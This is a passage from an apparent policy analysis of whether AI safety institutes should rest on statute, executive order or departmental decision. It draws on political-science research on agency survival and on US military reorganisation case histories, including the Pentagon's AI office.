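The theories so far mostly assume that an expert can resolve uncertainty. A rule in an AI mandate may also stop working after Congress passes it. Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, call this drift and model it over two periods. In the first, a legislature passes a statute that either fixes a policy or gives an agency some choice. A shock then pushes outcomes in one direction or the other, with equal probability. Everyone sees the shock, so the agency knows no more than the legislature, but it can respond faster because a new statute needs the votes of the median legislator and of a pivotal legislator on each side.

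In a hypothetical example, the median legislator prefers an outcome of 0, the two pivotal legislators prefer −2 and 2, and a fixed statute at first produces 0. A shock then moves the outcome to 1. The median legislator wants to restore 0, but the legislator at 2 prefers 1 to 0 and blocks the amendment. An agency that preferred 0 could have restored it without a vote.

Even the pivotal legislators would accept such an agency in advance. If losses are measured as squared distances, each of them loses 4 for certain when the agency keeps the outcome at 0. Under the fixed statute, each has an equal chance of losing 1 or 9, an average of 5. But once the shock has happened, the legislator who gained from it would block delegation too. Congress may therefore find it easiest to give officials the power to update an AI institute's tests if it acts before anyone knows whether the next change in the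 technology will favour supporters or opponents of testing.

If a larger shock moved the outcome to 3, both pivotal legislators would want to bring it at least part of the way back, so Congress could amend the law. Moderate drift is more likely to persist, which may be a greater danger for an institute whose tests slowly become less useful than for one that fails visibly.

Callander and Krehbiel conclude that delegation can leave legislators better off, although a majority will usually restrict the agency's choices to benefit itself and leave some drift uncorrected. Their result depends on the agency being autonomous and having stable goals, but the US institute answers to a Commerce Secretary who changes with the president. Political conflict can make even a badly outdated rule better than a flexible one. If elections moved the agency's preferred outcome between −2 and 2, the median legislator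 in the example would lose 4 each period, compared with 1 under the fixed statute.

### A small model of the trade-off

A simple model can compare the harm from an outdated role with the harm from losing a needed one. All its numbers are invented for illustration. One unit of harm is the amount caused by one year in which the institute's role no longer fits the technology.

Under a rigid statute, the expected loss per year is *p* × *d* × *c*. Here *p* is the chance that the role becomes outdated in a given year, *d* is the number of years Congress takes to amend the law, and *c* is the harm from each year the role stays outdated. With *p* = 0.5, *d* = 3 and *c* = 1, the expected loss is 1.5 per year.

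Under an executive order, the expected loss per year is *h* × *r* × *L*, where *h* is the chance that a government removes a role that is still needed, *r* is the number of years until someone restores it, and *L* is the loss from each year without it. With *h* = 0.25, *r* = 2 and *L* = 2, the expected loss is 1.0 per year.

The executive order does better with these numbers, but moderate changes to them reverse the result. In the table, one value changes at a time and the others stay at their starting values.

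| Quantity | Starting value | The rigid statute does better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that the role becomes outdated (*p*) | 0.5 | below 0.33 |
| Years to amend the statute (*d*) | 3 | below 2 |
| Yearly cost of misfit (*c*) | 1 | below 0.67 |
| Yearly chance of losing a needed role (*h*) | 0.25 | above 0.375 |
| Years until someone restores the role (*r*) | 2 | above 3 |
| Yearly cost without the role (*L*) | 2 | above 3 |

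Now suppose that the statute lets officials settle 80% of misfits in a quarter of a year and leaves the other 20% to Congress. The loss from misfit falls to 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 3) = 0.4. Before counting any risk of removal, this statute does better than the order if officials can settle more than about 36% of misfits.

The risk of removal could cancel that advantage, because an official who can update a role can also shrink it to almost nothing. Each year without the role still adds 2 to the loss, and restoring it still takes two years. The flexible statute does better than the order only while the yearly chance of such a removal is below 0.15, so the wording of the delegation matters a great deal. At 0.25, the same chance as under the order, the statute's total loss would be 1.4.

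The model favours both simpler forms because it omits some of their drawbacks. It assumes that the president can update an order instantly and that nobody can undermine a rigid statute. The second assumption is hard to believe after what happened to USAID in 2025. The model also omits Horn's concern that companies and staff may hold back because they expect a removal, even in years when none happens.

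No source gives these six values for AI safety institutes. The ten months that the National AI Initiative Act took to pass would understate *d*, which also includes the time before anyone introduces a bill. Figures on how long agencies survive don't directly measure *h*, because an agency can survive after losing its role. People would also disagree about *L*, because they disagree about which roles are still needed.

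## Statistics: how long agencies and executive orders last, and what reorganisation costs

Counts of closed agencies and revoked orders are the closest available evidence on how often governments remove roles that are still needed. Political scientists have studied how often US agencies close and which kinds close soonest, and a few have studied how long executive orders last. Most of the figures on US agencies stop at 1997.

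### How often agencies close

Scholars used to assume that federal agencies almost never close. The best-known numbers come from Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which found that about 15% of the agencies inside executive departments in 1923 no longer existed in 1973. Kaufman counted 421 agencies in all and only 27 closures.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, argued that Kaufman's sample missed short-lived agencies that opened and closed between the two dates he compared, such as one that lasted from 1930 to 1950. It also left out agencies outside the departments, which may be less secure. Lewis used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, to list the agencies that the government created between 1946 and 1997. Of these 426 agencies, 251 (59%) had closed by the end of the period. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic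 Deaths* also gives 59%, but Lewis's article prints 62%.

Studies of this kind estimate a hazard rate, the probability that an agency closes in a given year if it has lasted until then. Lewis's data cover 6,550 agency-years, one for each calendar year that each agency existed. Dividing the 251 closures by 6,550 gives an average hazard of 3.8% a year. If that rate stayed constant, an agency would have about a two-in-three chance of lasting ten years.

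Kaufman's 15% over fifty years is about 0.3% a year, less than a tenth of Lewis's rate. The difference in samples probably explains much of this gap, but they also studied different periods. Lewis's data leave out the New Deal agencies of the 1930s, which Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen studied in 2010. Lewis warns against assuming that older agencies were more durable, since people tend to remember the ones that survived.

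Lewis found that an agency is about 67% more likely to close in a given year when the president is from a different party than the president who was in office when it was created. This has applied to the US institute since January 2025, when President Trump succeeded President Biden, under whom it began. The risk of closure is about twice as high when one party controls both the presidency and Congress as it is under divided government. It also more than doubles in wartime, when presidents rearrange agencies to support the war effort. A new majority in the House made no clear difference on its own.

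### What counts as a closure

These figures describe the survival of organisations. Lewis counted an agency as closed if the manual listed it as terminated, unless it had only changed its name or moved intact into a larger agency. He also counted an agency as closed if its name, location and functions all changed, even though its staff and some of its work continued.

Very different events therefore count as the same thing. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, they closed the Bureau of Mines, and most of its functions ended. They also closed the National Biological Service, but most of its staff and functions went to the US Geological Survey. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it closed four smaller narcotics agencies. These count as four terminations in the data, even though the change gave people who wanted tougher drug enforcement what they wanted.

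For AI testing, the function is what matters, but Lewis (2004) acknowledges in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* that he measures "the durability of organizational structure not function". He notes that other agencies almost always take over a closed agency's functions.

An agency's lifespan can be a poor measure of how long its role lasts, as the early history of federal action against job discrimination shows. Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, describe how President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Fair Employment Practices Commission by executive order when Congress would not pass any civil rights law. The commission could investigate discrimination in the defence industries but could not prosecute anyone. Presidents Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy each set up a new body with a new name and stronger powers.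 The government's role grew for two decades, although a count of organisations would show only a series of short-lived bodies.

The data can also understate change, because an agency can survive while its role changes or shrinks. Under Lewis's rules, the UK and US institutes both survived their renamings in 2025 because neither moved to another organisation. The data would not show any change in what they tested. The Social Security Administration took on some new responsibilities when it became independent in 1994, but Lewis did not count it as a new agency because it kept its name.

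In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) left out cases in which an agency loses so much of its budget that it exists only on paper, partly because they thought such cases were rare. These cases look less rare after 2025, when the Department of Education lost about half its staff, though it would still count as surviving in their analysis.

A record of every change in a body's tasks would be more useful here. The Norwegian State Administration Database comes closer to this, because it records many kinds of reorganisation as well as the creation and abolition of organisations. Hajnal published a mapping of Hungarian government organisations in 2012. Lewis's data include nothing similar for the United States, but he suggests that the share of agencies lost would be even higher if it included those whose mission had changed beyond recognition.

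### Whether a statute helps an agency last

Agencies that Congress created by statute have lasted longer than those that presidents or department heads created. The middle columns of this table come from Howell and Lewis, who studied 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995. The last column is calculated from Carpenter and Lewis's estimates for a similar group.

| How the agency began | Number of agencies | Average years observed | Share with their own line in the budget | Yearly risk of closing, if executive order = 1 |
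|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 180 | 17.6 | 70.8% | 0.35 |
| Reorganisation plan | 30 | 18.6 | 86.7% | 0.43 |
| Departmental order | 172 | 12.1 | 48.5% | 0.68 |
| Executive order | 43 | 8.8 | 41.9% | 1 |

The average lifetimes understate how long agencies last, because many of the agencies still existed when the data ended in 1997. An agency that opened in 1990 and still exists today counts as having lasted seven years. The estimates in the last column adjust for this and for differences in party control, war, unemployment and whether the agency had its own budget line.

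The row for departmental orders is the most relevant to the institutes in London and Washington. Agencies created by departmental order had about two-thirds of the yearly risk of those created by executive order, and about twice the risk of statutory ones. Agencies created by a president were therefore no safer than those created by a department secretary, and may have been shorter-lived. The difference between these two groups is uncertain, because the margin of error for the departmental agencies' risk runs from about half that of the executive-order agencies to almost the same, and only 43 agencies began by executive order.

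It is better established that agencies created by statute last longer. In his first study, Lewis found that they were about half as likely to close in a given year as all other agencies combined, whereas Kaufman had found no difference. In his 2004 article, Lewis estimated that statutory agencies were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to last fifteen years, and 20 to 30 points more likely to last fifty.

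The agencies in Carpenter and Lewis's study closed at an average rate of 3.6% a year. Combining that average with the ratios above gives rough yearly closure rates of 7% for agencies created by executive order, 5% for those created by departmental order and 2.5% for those created by statute. The simple model of the trade-off used a 25% yearly chance of losing a needed role, which is far higher than any of these. At 7%, the model's expected yearly loss under an executive order would fall from 1.0 to about 0.3, compared with 1.5 under a rigid statute.

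The 7% figure would be stronger evidence for executive orders if it counted ended roles rather than closed agencies. It leaves out roles that a government ended while keeping the agency, which makes it too low, and includes closed agencies whose roles moved elsewhere, which makes it too high. The average for all agencies may also understate the risk to an AI institute, because presidents openly disagree about AI.

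Lewis's 2004 article also tested the effect of insulation, meaning design features that make a body harder for the current government to redirect or abolish. Insulated agencies generally lived longer, although Lewis had doubted that the protections would last because a new majority can repeal them. He estimated that about 60% of agencies outside the normal White House budget review would last fifty years, compared with 20% of other agencies. Fixed terms for an agency's leaders had a weaker effect, with estimates of 35% for agencies that had them and 25% for those that didn't. The estimated effect of a congressional exemption from reorganisation plans was very large but unreliable, because only one exempt agency ever closed.

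After Lewis adjusted for other features, agencies with a single head were about three times as likely to last fifty years as those run by a board or commission. He suggests that commissions are easier targets because critics have long called them slow and unable to plan. Supporters who want to protect an AI institute by giving it a board would also need to add fixed terms or a rule about party balance.

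### Why the comparison is not causal

Statutory agencies might have lasted longer even without a statute, because politicians do not choose legal forms at random. Statutory agencies tend to be larger. Those with their own budget line had an average initial budget request of $4.1 billion in 1992 dollars, compared with $174 million for agencies created by executive order. An agency with more money usually has more people who would fight its closure.

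Support in Congress also affects how long agencies last. Howell and Lewis argue that presidents would generally prefer a statute, and act alone when Congress is too divided to pass one. They measured division by the spread of members' voting records. As Congress went from relatively united to relatively divided, the probability that a new agency came from executive action rose by 10% on one measure and 18% on another. Agencies created this way often lack strong support in Congress, so they might have died early under any legal form.

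The figures may also understate how much a statute protects an agency. Congress adds protections when it expects a president to be hostile, as the theory of insulation predicts, so the best-protected agencies may face the most determined opponents. Lewis's results barely changed when he adjusted for divided government at the time of creation and for the type of work an agency did, but he could not measure how much support each agency had from outside groups. The bias from size and support is probably larger than the bias from presidential hostility, so a statute probably extends an agency's life by less than the raw gap in lifetimes.

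Codification, in which Congress gives an existing agency a basis in statute, blurs the categories further. President Kennedy created the Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, by executive order after Republicans in Congress had rejected the idea. When Congress came to codify it, the Peace Corps already had 600 volunteers working in eight countries, and Howell and Lewis say that Congress had little choice but to keep funding it. Because the studies classify agencies by how they began, the Peace Corps's survival counts in favour of executive orders, even though it has had a statute for most of its life.

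The US institute might not have qualified for these studies. Lewis left out research institutions and offices too small to be listed in the government manual, and the institute is a technical centre inside a larger agency, with a budget of around $10 million. Small bodies may be easier to close than the agencies in his sample, or they may escape attention.

### The age of greatest risk

The risk of closure also changes as an agency ages. In one traditional view, an agency is weakest when new and grows safer as it wins allies. Theories of insulation suggest that the risk instead rises over time, because the coalition that designed the agency's protections gradually breaks up.

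Carpenter and Lewis proposed a third pattern, in which an agency's risk of being closed starts low, rises, and then falls. When politicians create an agency, they do not know whether it will work well or follow their wishes, and they learn mainly from rare events such as scandals or visible failures. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so they wait for such evidence before acting. The risk should therefore rise while they learn and fall once the worst agencies have gone.

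They tested this on 398 agencies, excluding those meant to be temporary. The risk of closure rose until an agency was about five years old, then mostly declined. The timing of the peak is uncertain, because separate estimates for each year could not distinguish year two from year five. The smooth curves peaked somewhere between five and twelve years, and the article's conclusion gives twelve. The pattern remained after they adjusted for changes in party control. They did not check whether closures followed scandals or failures, so the explanation has less support than the pattern itself.

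The US institute turned three in November 2026, so it is in or just before the period when agencies are most at risk. A statute would protect it most if Congress passed one soon. But Congress would then have to decide the institute's long-term role with only a few years of evidence about its work. Politicians are usually still learning whether an agency of that age deserves to last.

### How long executive orders last

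About three-quarters of all executive orders have never been revoked, but this figure overstates their durability because many remain on the books long after they have stopped having any effect. In 1986 President Reagan used a single order to revoke more than 360 others that the White House described as obsolete or inactive. These revocations make up nearly a quarter of all those in the main dataset.

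*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) is one of the few statistical studies of how long executive orders last. It tries to explain an order's lifetime partly by fixed characteristics of the order itself. The main effects are weaker when the analysis leaves out the order Reagan used to revoke many earlier ones at once. Most of those earlier orders had already served their purpose, so revoking them changed less than when a new president revokes a rival's policy.

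Counts of orders revoked or amended early in recent presidencies are more relevant to AI policy. In his first year, George W. Bush revoked 25 of President Clinton's orders and amended eight. Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's orders in 2009 and amended four. After taking office in 2017, Donald Trump revoked eleven of Obama's and amended two. These are small shares of the orders that each predecessor left, but new presidents choose the ones they most dislike. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months, and the average lifetime of all orders would have been a poor guide to how long it would survive.

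Together, the three presidents revoked 45 orders and amended 14. Amendment better suits an AI institute whose role has gone out of date, since it can change one task and leave the others in place. The figures suggest that a change of party more often leads to revocation than to amendment, though a new order can bring back parts of an old one. Thrower, writing on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, says research is still needed on whether drafting an order that changes an earlier one differs fundamentally from drafting a wholly new one.

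Some presidential actions last because they change the politics around them. *Persistent Unilateral Action* models a group that has a sympathetic president but is too weak to get a law through Congress. The president's action can start a cycle that strengthens the group and softens the opposition, which gives a later president less reason to reverse the policy. The Peace Corps fits this model, because interest groups had grown up around it before Congress voted. AI testing has less obvious beneficiaries. The public may gain from it without noticing, and the companies that take part also bear some of the burden.

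### Ministers and agencies in Britain

A British minister can close or merge many bodies without a vote in Parliament, so American figures may not apply to the UK institute. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied how long UK executive agencies survived between 1989 and 2012. These agencies do government work inside a department but have their own managers and performance targets.

Politics mattered more than performance in whether an agency closed. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that received a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them. Agencies that depended less on money voted by Parliament were somewhat less likely to close.

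Doing its job well may therefore not protect an institute that relies on a departmental decision, and a new minister from the same party can be a threat. If the UK institute followed the same pattern, its high public profile and dependence on government money would put it at greater risk. But unlike most executive agencies, it is small and technical, and it does work that ministers can present abroad as a national achievement.

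### What closing or moving an agency costs

Costs are much harder to find than dates. According to Carpenter and Lewis, very little research has tested directly whether closing agencies saves money. They list several short-term costs:

- severance pay, payments for unused leave, and help with relocation or finding new jobs
- compensation for groups that relied on the agency
- extra spending elsewhere to win the votes or approval needed for the closure
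- the expense of setting up a replacement, if the government still has to do the work

Continuing an agency's programmes elsewhere can cancel most of the savings from closing it. In 1996, when some Republicans wanted to abolish the Department of Energy, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary defended it by telling Congress that most of its programmes would have to continue somewhere else. She cited an estimate by the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, that President Reagan's earlier proposals to close the department would have saved a total of $3.5 million, from abolishing the secretary's office and staff.

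Carpenter and Lewis also found indirect evidence that closing agencies doesn't save money quickly. Closures were less common when the federal deficit was larger, although governments should close more agencies when they are short of money if doing so brings quick savings. An agency that always faced a deficit one standard deviation larger (about $100 billion in 1995 dollars) would be more than 15 percentage points more likely to last fifty years.

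Carpenter and Lewis interpret this as a sign that governments cannot easily afford the upfront cost of closing agencies. Another explanation is that governments with spare money create large new agencies and fold smaller ones into them. When they adjusted for the number of new agencies each year, the effect shrank, and in one of their three models it was no longer statistically significant. The result is suggestive, but it does not show how much a reorganisation costs.

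James and colleagues found that replacement agencies in Britain performed no better than the ones ministers had closed. Their study covered whole agencies, so it does not rule out gains from moving a single task, such as cyber testing, to a body with better access to secret information.

For an institute the size of the American one, redundancy payments would be small compared with the loss of its specialists and its agreements with developers. Carpenter and Lewis consider it virtually impossible to recreate the same agency after closing it. A government that closed its testing institute and later changed its mind could quickly restore the legal authority, especially if a departmental decision were enough, but would have to assemble a new team.

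## Case histories from the armed services

The history of the US armed services shows more about how agencies' tasks change than counts of closed agencies do. Since 1947 the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps have argued over their roles, often because of a new technology such as the atomic bomb, the missile or the helicopter. Those roles have been set at different times by statutes, executive orders, departmental directives and agreements between generals. Most of the disputes took place inside one department, which allows some comparison between legal forms. They are a less reliable guide to small bodies, because a service with many thousands of members and long-standing supporters in Congress can defend its role far better than a testing institute can.

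### Service roles after 1947

Before the Second World War the Army and the Navy were separate departments. The main statement of their roles was a non-binding five-page paper from 1927, two pages of which dealt with aircraft. *Evolution of Department of Defense Directive 5100.01* (Eilon, Lyon and colleagues, 2020), a history by Pentagon staff, describes how little the paper helped when the two services had to plan the 1942 invasion of North Africa. A House committee held hearings on creating a single defence department in April 1944. Congress took more than three years after that to pass the National Security Act of 1947, because the Navy fought to keep its aircraft and the Marine Corps feared for its existence.

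The National Security Act created a separate Air Force and a Secretary of Defense with few powers, and described the services' functions in general terms. President Truman signed it on 26 July 1947 and issued *Executive Order 9877* (Truman Library) the same day to fill in the details. The order gave the Air Force "the strategic air force of the United States" and all military aviation not assigned to another service. It let the Navy choose its own types of aircraft for tasks such as hunting submarines. The order did not mention atomic weapons, so it did not settle whether the Navy could carry them on its ships.

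The order allowed the Marines "limited land operations" in connection with seizing naval bases, while the Act allowed whatever land operations were essential to a naval campaign. The Act's wording survives in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. The difference mattered because the Army wanted limits on the size and capabilities of the Marine Corps. An encyclopedia article, *The Key West Agreement*, says the immediate purpose of the talks that followed was to reconcile the two documents.

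James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, brought the service chiefs together at Key West, Florida, in March 1948. On 21 April, *Executive Order 9950* (Truman, 1948) revoked in a single sentence the earlier order, which had lasted less than nine months. Forrestal replaced it that day with a new statement of functions, a departmental decision that Truman had directed him to issue.

Changing the document took a few weeks, but the dispute went on for years. The new text confirmed that the Marines would have their own aircraft and that the Navy could carry out air and land operations incidental to fighting at sea. Eilon and colleagues quote the historian David Johnson, who thought the agreement essentially let each service keep its traditional territory and so guaranteed duplication. The agreement also did not settle who would control nuclear weapons. Forrestal held another conference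 at Newport, Rhode Island, that August, where the Navy accepted temporary Air Force control of the atomic weapons organisation and the Air Force accepted that the Navy needed nuclear weapons too.

The quarrel resumed over money in 1949, when Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, cancelled a large new aircraft carrier and funded the Air Force's B-36 bomber instead. The Navy Secretary and several admirals resigned.

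The Defense Department reissued a revised version of the Key West Agreement as a directive in 1954. That directive, now numbered 5100.01, still assigns the services their functions. Department of Defense (2010) is the latest full reissue, and the Department of Defense's *OP&DS Organizational Support* lists a limited update in September 2020. Statutes establish the services and state their broad purposes, while the directive, which the Secretary can rewrite, supplies much of the detail. Congress has kept this arrangement for more than seventy years, which suggests that it can accept a broad statutory mandate combined with a more flexible list of tasks.

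### The 1958 Act and its exception for new weapons

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. President Eisenhower had wanted to reorganise the Pentagon since taking office, and he used the alarm over the launch to press for a stronger Secretary of Defense and a shorter chain of command. He sent Congress a message on 3 April 1958, lobbied its leaders over breakfast and asked company heads to lobby them too. The Defense Reorganization Act became law about four months later, on 6 August. Congress rejected his request to give the Secretary one lump sum to divide among the services.

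The Act's rules on moving functions are now in section 125 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. The section directs the Secretary to transfer, merge or abolish functions where this would make the department more effective or remove duplication. However, a function that a law has assigned to the department or one of its officers "may not be substantially transferred, reassigned, consolidated, or abolished". The section makes two exceptions:

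- During hostilities, or when they are imminent, the president can move any such function within the department, including the basic roles of the services. The move lasts until he decides that the danger has passed.
- At any time, the Secretary can "assign or reassign the development and operational use of new weapons or weapons systems". The recipient must be one or more of the armed forces or of the military departments that run them.

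Congress passed the exception for new weapons in 1958, and it was still in force in August 2025. In 1966 Congress added a condition that the Secretary report to Congress before eliminating or substantially reducing a major weapons system, but it removed the condition in 1990.

This exception is the closest precedent in these cases for a law that anticipates technical change. Congress protected the roles it knew about and let an official decide who would handle weapons that did not yet exist. Its wording has limits that would matter for AI. The section does not define "new", and its list of recipients leaves out defence agencies such as the NSA. The exception covers the development and use of a weapon, so it probably would not cover tests of a commercial AI model that might help someone attack a computer network.

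The exception's long survival shows that Congress can accept it, but is weak evidence that the exception makes reassignment faster. Secretaries may have had enough power to make reassignments without it. In 1956, two years before the Act, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson used a memorandum to address disputes over several technologies, including intermediate-range ballistic missiles.

Until 1986, section 125 gave the Secretary more freedom. He could substantially move even a statutory function if he reported the plan to Congress and Congress did not reject it. Presidents had similar reorganisation authority at the time, and *Chadha* had put such vetoes in legal doubt in 1983. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, a major reform of the military's command structure, removed the option. The Secretary now needs one of the two exceptions or a new law to make a substantial change to a statutory function.

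The Department of Defense's *Functional Transfers* (1996) explains that unspent funds and civilian employees can follow a function moved under section 125, if the White House budget office approves. That would help a Secretary of Defense who moved AI work between two parts of the Pentagon, but not a president who moved it there from NIST.

### ARPA loses its space programme

On 7 February 1958, four months after Sputnik, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy signed a directive creating the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), now called DARPA. DARPA's *ARPA is born* lists the agency's first research areas as space technology, missile defence and solid rocket fuels. For most of that year, ARPA had authority over the armed services' space projects.

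Within a month, the White House was planning to divide this work. A memorandum by Eisenhower's aide Goodpaster (1958) records a meeting on 5 March about a civilian space agency. The president's science adviser proposed building it around an existing aeronautics research body and leaving military space work to ARPA. In July Congress passed a law creating NASA, which opened on 1 October. ARPA lost a rocket programme run by Wernher von Braun's engineers to NASA, and in 1959 it handed over TIROS, a weather satellite programme it had started the year before.

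ARPA then lost its lead in military space as well. The U.S. Air Force's *An Air Force History* dates this loss to 1959. A later Department of Defense directive, *Development of Space Systems*, cites a memorandum on satellites and space vehicles that the Secretary sent on 18 September 1959. ARPA had held its original role for about nineteen months.

This case shows the advantages of a departmental decision most clearly. McElroy could set up ARPA without waiting for Congress, and projects began before the government had decided who should run them permanently. The transfers did not ruin the work, and DARPA describes TIROS, one of the transferred projects, as the prototype for today's weather satellite systems. ARPA survived because it had other research to do and could take on more.

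ARPA lost work easily, which also shows how little a directive protected it from larger organisations. According to the Air Force history, tension between the services increased in 1959. The Air Force struggled to regain projects it had lost, and it objected when the Navy asked for a joint military space command. The Air Force has an interest in how the story looks, but its account makes it hard to argue that technical merit alone decided who got the work.

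Congress created NASA by statute less than ten months after Sputnik, so statutes are not always slower than directives. Congress can act quickly when people agree that something has gone badly wrong.

### Three divisions and three air wings

Some mandates contain numbers, which are harder to reinterpret than general language. The best-known military example is a 1952 law that protects the Marine Corps. In 1950 President Truman had written to a congressman that the Marines were "the Navy's police force" and would stay that way while he was president, and he had to apologise when the letter became public. Supporters in Congress proposed the law to prevent anyone from disbanding the Corps. The Secretary of Defense, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of the Navy all testified against it, but it passed in June.

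The law requires the Corps to have "not less than three combat divisions and three air wings". In 2020 this requirement appeared likely to get in the way of a major change. General David Berger, the Commandant of the Marine Corps, announced Force Design 2030, a ten-year plan to prepare the Marines for fighting among islands and coasts, with China as a main concern. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Marine Corps Force Design Initiative* (2025) lists the main cuts to ground forces:

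| Part of the Marine Corps | Before | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Tank battalions | 2 | 0 |
| Infantry battalions | 24 | 21 |
| Cannon artillery batteries | 21 | 5 |
| Amphibious vehicle companies | 6 | 4 |

The Corps also planned to cut 12,000 personnel, close several helicopter squadrons and put fewer F-35 jets in each squadron. In return it would get more drones, rocket artillery and anti-ship missiles. By Berger's April 2021 update, the Marines had removed all main battle tanks from their inventory.

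The statutory minimum did not stop any of these changes. It applies to the number of divisions and air wings, but not to the tanks, guns or aircraft in them. Spread evenly over three divisions, the cut in infantry battalions would take each from eight to seven and leave the number of divisions unchanged. The Congressional Research Service report describes no legal dispute over the minimum. It quotes the law only in a footnote, to explain the claim by supporters that the plan fits the Corps's statutory purpose more closely.

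The serious opposition was political. More than two dozen retired generals, including every living former commandant, campaigned against the plan and lobbied Congress. They argued that the Marines would lose the ability to fight as a complete force and that the new concepts were unproven. Members of Congress twice wrote to the budget committees in support of the plan, and Congress ordered an independent review in the defence law for the 2024 budget year. By late 2025 the Marines had carried out, or were carrying out, most of the original plan. They changed some parts after experiments, for example by enlarging their proposed infantry battalion from 735 Marines to 811. They also formed two of the new coastal regiments instead of three.

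The requirement may still have influenced the plan. Berger's staff knew the law and may never have considered cutting a whole division, so the law's effect would not appear in a list of abandoned proposals. But the case gives little support to the claim that numbers in a statute prevent reform. The numbers protected the organisation's existence and left its leaders free to replace much of what was inside it. Similarly, a law that required an AI institute to employ 100 testers would protect the institute's size without ensuring that the testers examined the most dangerous capabilities.

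Congress has updated other numerical requirements for the military when it wanted to. In January 2006 it required the Navy to keep at least 12 aircraft carriers, and that October it lowered the minimum to 11. In 2022 it added a minimum of 31 amphibious warfare ships. It made these changes through the annual defence bill, which gives it a chance to revise military mandates every year, whereas NIST has no annual policy bill of its own.

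### From the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to the Super Intelligence Office

The Pentagon's AI office is the closest case in subject matter, though its main job is getting the military to use AI, not testing it. It began as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). A departmental memorandum established the center on 27 June 2018, placed it under the department's Chief Information Officer and made it responsible for coordinating AI projects costing more than $15 million a year. Early projects included predicting when equipment would need maintenance and helping with disaster relief.

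In section 238 of the 2019 defence authorisation act, Congress gave a statutory basis to work that the department had already begun. The act became law on 13 August 2018, almost seven weeks after the memorandum, although the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) says that the department set up the center under section 238. Congress did not permanently fix the office's place in the department.

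In December 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to succeed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). The new office absorbed the JAIC and several other teams in 2022 and reported directly to Hicks, who said this would give it more power. The merger required no new law.

A 2019 law complicated one part of the reorganisation by requiring the department's Chief Data Officer to report through the Chief Information Officer. Hicks's memorandum therefore said that the data officer would be "operationally aligned" with the new AI office while continuing to report as the law required. This allowed the teams to cooperate but left the data officer with two lines of authority. The outdated reporting rule interfered with the reorganisation but did not prevent it.

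Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the office again on 14 August 2025, with immediate effect. It would now report to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, one level further from the top. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some former officials feared the change would look like a demotion. Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, said the move signalled to the force that AI was not a priority. Supporters expected closer links between research and use. An official quoted in MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* said that the office would keep all its statutory responsibilities and that the move would add no layers of review. The same article reported that many senior leaders and technical staff had left the office since President Trump's second term began.

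In May 2026 Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the new arrangement had let the office move much faster, though he had an interest in saying so. The office has stayed active. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* mentions a generative AI service that the Pentagon introduced in December 2025 and an $821 million order in July 2026 for work on a data platform. Neither shows whether the office would have done better or worse under the Deputy Secretary.

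The department renamed the office again on 13 November 2026, as the Super Intelligence Office. *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that existing programmes and partnerships would continue. The Pentagon's central AI office has had three names and three superiors in just over eight years.

Congress has set reporting lines by statute for other Pentagon offices, which helps to show what a more specific statute would have changed. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, once reported to the same Under Secretary. Senior officials reportedly said this had reduced its influence, and in 2023 Congress required its director to report directly to the Secretary. The Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new uses for existing weapons, has a statutory reporting line to the Deputy Secretary.

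In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put the Strategic Capabilities Office, the innovation unit and the AI office into a group led by the Under Secretary. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Announces Realignment of Innovation Ecosystem*, notes that the Strategic Capabilities Office kept its statutory reporting line and that the innovation unit's new director would report to Hegseth. The AI office had no similar provision and stayed under the Under Secretary. This is only one comparison of three offices, but it is fairer than most because they shared a department, a Secretary and a date.

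The protection was incomplete even for the two offices that had it. A law can guarantee an official's right to speak to the Secretary and still leave someone else in control of the official's resources. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Realigns Innovation Offices*, the Under Secretary would provide the two offices' administrative support and resources and align their work with the department's priorities. The director of the Strategic Capabilities Office also lost a separate designation as one of the Secretary's principal advisers.

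### Law or rivalry

People who blame legal rigidity for slow change in the military can cite the three years before the 1947 Act, section 125 and the Chief Data Officer's divided reporting line. The main counterargument, which Eilon and colleagues mostly support, is that the services would have resisted change whatever the legal form. They find that the services repeatedly resisted reforms that might reduce their powers, and that almost all major changes came when Congress or a Secretary gave specific orders after the services had visibly failed to work together. However, their history comes from the office that maintains the directive, and that office might notice the services' obstruction more readily than the department's own mistakes.

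From 1958 to 1986, the Secretary of Defense could propose moving statutory functions by reporting to Congress, without asking it to pass a law. The functions of the department and its main parts still stayed largely the same, although successive administrations set up committees to study reform. This is rough evidence that law was not the main obstacle to major reassignments, and that an easier legal procedure is not enough to bring them about. Some of the stability, however, may mean that the existing roles worked well enough.

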